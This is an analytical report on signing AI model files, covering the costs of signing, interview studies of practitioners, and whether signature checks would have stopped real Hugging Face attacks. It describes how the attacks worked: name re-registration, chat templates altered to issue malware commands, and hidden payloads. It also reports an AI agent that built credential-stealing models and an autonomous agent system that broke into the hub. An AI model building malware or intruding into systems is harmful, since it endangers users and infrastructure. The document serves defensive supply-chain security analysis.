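Publishers do most of the work of signing, but it protects only users who check the signatures. Hubs could make both signing and checking easier, though it is unclear whether enough people want this for a hub to fund it. In interviews, security specialists described companies that sign everything they release but check very little of what they receive. The malicious models that researchers reported on Hugging Face in May and November 2026 came from the attackers' own accounts, so they would often have passed a signature check.

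### Who pays and who gains?

A publisher has to set up a signing identity, sign every release, and tell users which signer to expect. If it makes a mistake, users see a failed check and complain. Signing prevents others from passing off an altered copy as the publisher's own, but only to users who check the signature, so the publisher gains nothing if nobody checks.

CoSAI predicts that customers will trust careful producers more and buy more from them, and that regulated companies will approve new models faster if software can verify the producer's claims. It has no sales figures to support these predictions. CoSAI also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is far too strong. A signature can help a publisher show that a harmful copy was not its own, but if the signed model is faulty, the signature is good evidence that the publisher released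 it.

Checking a signature takes time. Users have to install a tool, find the expected signer and hash many gigabytes, and they will almost always find nothing wrong. They also benefit when somebody else finds and reports an altered model, so each user has a reason to leave the checking to others.

A hub could sign models at upload, as in Kaggle's prototype, and keep the list of expected signers, so that thousands of publishers and users would not have to do this work separately. The hub would have to pay for the computing and for staff to handle failed checks. Checking uploads would help protect the hub, but publishers' signatures also let outsiders detect the hub's own failures.

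NVIDIA may have started signing early because it both does the work and gets the benefit. It publishes models, runs the catalog and sells to companies with security departments. On Hugging Face, Meta would sign its models and the hub would display the signatures, but most of the protection would go to users outside both companies.

### What security specialists say about signing

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organizations about signing ordinary software. The median interview lasted 50 minutes. The researchers found a large gap between signing and checking:

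- All 18 practitioners said their teams sign the finished product.
- Fourteen said their teams sign changes to the source code, but only three check those signatures.
- Three check signatures on software from outside the company, and they treat even this as optional.

One engineer said not much would happen if a colleague stopped signing. Another participant's company had put significant engineering work into signing hundreds of container images a day, but as far as the participant knew, none of its customers verified the signatures.

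The most common obstacle was managing keys, which ten people mentioned. Six had trouble fitting signing into their other tools, and six complained that nobody verifies the signatures. Five said engineers lack the expertise to set up signing.

The specialists also disagreed about how much signing matters. Ten thought a signature was enough to establish where software came from. Seven considered it useful mainly alongside other records, such as a list of the software's components. Four described signing as something people do to satisfy a requirement. (Some held more than one of these views.)

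Security failures rarely led teams to change how they sign. Each participant described one failure, and four of the 18 were deliberate attacks. The only failure that prompted a change was a vulnerability that nobody had exploited. This fits the registry data, in which mandates raised signing rates but publicized attacks had no clear effect.

A second paper looks at the tools. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, asked what practitioners like and dislike about Sigstore. Of the 17 participants, 13 worked at organizations that use it. Eight praised how easy it is to use, and several were glad to stop distributing long-lived keys. The complaints were mostly about running it in a large company:

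| Complaint | Participants |
|---|---|
| The public log, mostly because it could expose private information or doesn't suit offline machines | 6 |
| Limits on how many signatures the public service will create, or delays | 6 |
| Poor or outdated documentation | 6 |
| Missing support for other tools | 3 |
| Lack of dedicated support and maintenance | 3 |

Some companies wanted a private copy of Sigstore to avoid the first two problems, but only two participants reported using local or customized deployments. Hardly anyone mentioned monitoring the log, which is worrying because misuse recorded there goes unnoticed if nobody checks.

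The two papers almost certainly analyze the same interviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both report 18 interviews and 506 coded notes, and their participant tables match almost line by line. The researchers also tried to run a survey but got only seven usable responses in five months. The participants are an unusual group, since the researchers recruited the first six from the organizing committee of a cloud software conference and some participants had helped build Sigstore. If even these people rarely verify signatures, others probably do so less often.

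### Which findings carry over to models?

The gap between signing and checking very likely carries over from software to models, since few people seem to download the tool needed to check a model. The habit of re-signing probably carries over too. Six of the specialists work at companies where someone reviews outside software and then signs off on it, a practice that would suit models well because a company usually relies on far fewer models than software packages.

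The limits on Sigstore's public service would matter a great deal to a hub that signed every upload, but less to a model developer, who may release a few models a month. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November. The total had grown by very roughly 3,000 a day since July, not counting updates to existing models. A hub of this size would need its own signing service or an agreement with Sigstore.

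Worries about the public log should carry over to only some model signers. A developer that publishes its weights has little to hide, but a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own data may not want the model's name in a public record.

Signing is more valuable for models than for ordinary software because fewer other safeguards are available. The specialists who ignore signatures say they rely instead on reading the code, scanning it, or rebuilding it from source. Nobody can review weights by reading them, and few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model to compare the result.

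Many people who publish models are researchers or hobbyists with no security team to set up signing. The obstacles that specialists reported are probably worse for them, unless the hub or the training software handles the signing.

### The case for signing, and the case for other safeguards

Supporters favor signing because models pass through many hands. Google argues that an attacker could tamper with a model at any handover by adjusting the weights, adding a hidden behavior that only certain inputs trigger, or putting harmful code in the file. It says most of these attacks would fail if developers signed models during training and everyone checked the signatures before each use, provided nobody had compromised the training systems. In the long run, Google wants machine-learning frameworks to sign and verify models automatically, so that developers don't have to change their code.

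In its case study for CoSAI, NVIDIA argues that signing matters because AI agents can now read files and operate other software, so a tampered model could steal data or misuse its access. CoSAI itself emphasizes that signatures remove the need to trust the hub, saying they eliminate the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true only for users who check signatures against the right signer.

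Supporters can also point to evidence from ordinary software. Kalu, Singla and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a quarter of publicly reported supply-chain attacks from 2010 to 2021 exploited missing or faulty signing. Signing would not necessarily have prevented all of them, and attacks on models may follow a different pattern.

A skeptic can accept all of this and still give signing a lower priority. Most attackers can open a free account, upload something harmful under an attractive name, and wait for people to download it, without having to break into Meta's account or intercept a download. In that case, safer file formats, scanning and better control of accounts would do more good for the same effort. The specialists who rely on reviews and scans seem to have reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software.

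### Would verification have stopped real attacks?

Recent incidents on Hugging Face offer a rough test of two rules a loader could apply. Both are stricter than accepting any valid signature, which would not be much of an obstacle to attackers. The first rule requires the expected signature only from publishers known to sign. The second, which a company might choose, accepts only signers on an approved list.

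In May 2026, somebody copied the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The instructions were to run a script, which downloaded a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The script fetched its commands in a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, so a user who glanced at the code might have mistaken the attack for a safety check.

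Neither rule would have helped much. Open-OSS had never promised to sign anything, so the first rule would have allowed the model. The second would have blocked it from loading, but the harmful script ran before any loader was involved, so a company would have needed to check the repository at download. A clear label for OpenAI's real account might have protected more people than a signature.

The figure of 244,000 downloads comes from HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), which calls it "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns. The names are direct evidence only about the likes, but the downloads also arrived in under 18 hours. Nobody has reported how many people ran the script, so 244,000 can't be treated as the number of victims.

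**Re-registered account names.** Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could take over the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The attack works like this:

1. A developer deletes its account, and the hub makes the name available again.
2. An attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name.
3. Programs that still request the old name receive the attacker's model.

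Sometimes the developer has first moved its models to a new account. The hub then redirects requests for the old name, so users' code keeps working and they have no reason to update it. Once the attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and their code loads the malicious model instead.

Unit 42 tried this on models offered through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and in both cases gained access to the machine that ran the model. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. They removed their malicious code afterward, and they do not describe a criminal attack that used the method. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose authors had disappeared.

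Signing would have worked well here if the original developer had signed. The attacker has the right account name but can't sign as the old developer. The list of expected signers would have to outlast the deleted account, because otherwise the new owner could enter a new signer. Other remedies would take less effort. The hub could retire deleted names for good, and Unit 42 advises users to pin an exact commit, which the attacker's new repository would not contain.

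**An AI agent's malicious models.** On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported fake models from a new account. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the models, directed by someone JFrog could not identify. The first, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, contained code to steal passwords and keys from the servers that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys.

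The rule for known signers would have accepted these models because the account was new. An approved list would have refused them. Ordinary caution would also have stopped the main attack, which worked only if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets a model run its own Python code. The attack was also in pickle files and in the chat template. PyTorch's current defaults block the pickle version, and Transformers' current defaults block the template version.

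Scanning did less well. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model that contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. One uploader, Mir2k, had hidden a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of two model files, past the data that loaders read. Days later, Mir2k changed the chat templates to make the models begin each answer with a command that unpacks and starts the program.

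A signature would not have protected someone who trusted Mir2k, because Mir2k could have signed both the original files and the changed ones. Even a loader that checks the signer against earlier ones would have found a match. Pinning the earlier commit would have kept the hidden program from running. GGUF didn't protect users either, despite its reputation as a safe format, though the safetensors loader would have rejected a file with extra data at the end.

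The headline of Düzgün's article mentions more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is based on 2,428 downloads. The article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The scan looked for particular tricks in GGUF files, so the five malicious models it found are not the total on the hub.

In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's systems. They stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models.

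Supporters want publishers to sign models because of incidents like this one. If the intruders had altered a signed model, either rule would have detected the change, as long as the list of signers was stored somewhere the intruders couldn't reach. A signature from the hub might have been worthless, depending on which credentials the intruders had stolen. No tampering came to light, but someone who downloaded a signed Granite model that week could check it independently, while users of unsigned models had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

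| Incident | Signature required from publishers known to sign | Only approved signers accepted | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI model | No protection | Protects only if the company checks at download | Clearer labels for real accounts; not running the script |
| Re-registered names (demonstration) | Protects if the original developer signed | Protects | Retiring old names; pinning a commit |
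| AI agent's models | No protection | Protects | Default loading settings |
| Mir2k's GGUF files | No protection | Protects unless the company approved Mir2k | Pinning a commit; rejecting files with extra data |
| Break-in at the hub (no known tampering) | Would protect signed models | Would protect | Better security at the hub |

The approved list does best, but much of its success depends little on cryptography. In the three real attacks that used malicious models, the hub correctly reported which account had uploaded them, so a company could have blocked those accounts with a list of approved publishers and no signatures. Signatures add protection when the account name is no longer reliable, for example after someone re-registers the name, steals the password or breaks into the hub. They also detect changes made to a model after it is downloaded.

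The skeptics are right about most of the attacks on this list, but the list may be biased in their favor. Researchers find malicious programs because scanners can recognize them, while a small change to the weights of a trusted model might go unnoticed for years. The number of known attacks of that kind is therefore weak evidence of how many have happened.

### Laws, guidance and purchase terms

Governments have recommended signatures for models in non-binding guidance but have not generally required them. In 2023, the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, the US and other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which advise developers to share checksums or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. In 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners advised organizations that deploy AI systems to use signatures and checksums to confirm where each part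 of a system came from.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, companies that sell digital products have to protect programs and data from unauthorized changes and take care when they use other people's components. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. A manufacturer could sign its models to meet them, but the Act doesn't require signing. It also largely exempts free software that nobody makes money from, so it may not affect many of the models on public hubs.

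The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to tamper with them, including through poisoned pre-trained models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also protect them against cyberattacks. Again, the law does not prescribe a method. A signature could be part of a company's evidence that it took suitable precautions, but would not be enough by itself.

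CoSAI expects regulation to increase demand for signed records, and imagines software that produces compliance reports from them. But interview participants told Kalu, Singla and colleagues that laws and standards had no direct effect on whether their organizations signed software, though the rules did encourage them to list its components. In the paper on Sigstore, four participants said that standards or regulations had influenced their choice of tool, so rules may matter more once a company has decided to sign. One engineer told Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues that a standard had also helped to convince coworkers and had "sped up the process".

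Customers could demand signatures in their contracts. It is unclear whether any government or large company now does this for models. In the interviews, one firmware specialist's company wanted signatures on commercial software but probably didn't check them on open-source packages. A similar division seems likely for models. A bank can make a signed model a condition of buying NVIDIA's software, but it has no contract with someone who shares a quantized copy for free.

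Platforms may have more influence than laws or customers. A specialist at a large internet company said the company had signed its programs largely because operating systems would otherwise have blocked them. Hugging Face could apply milder pressure, for example by requiring signatures only from verified organizations or for models on its trending list. The fake OpenAI model reached the top of that list in less than a day. A signature requirement alone would not have kept it off, because the attacker could have signed the model. The hub could also have required the signer to match a verified organization.
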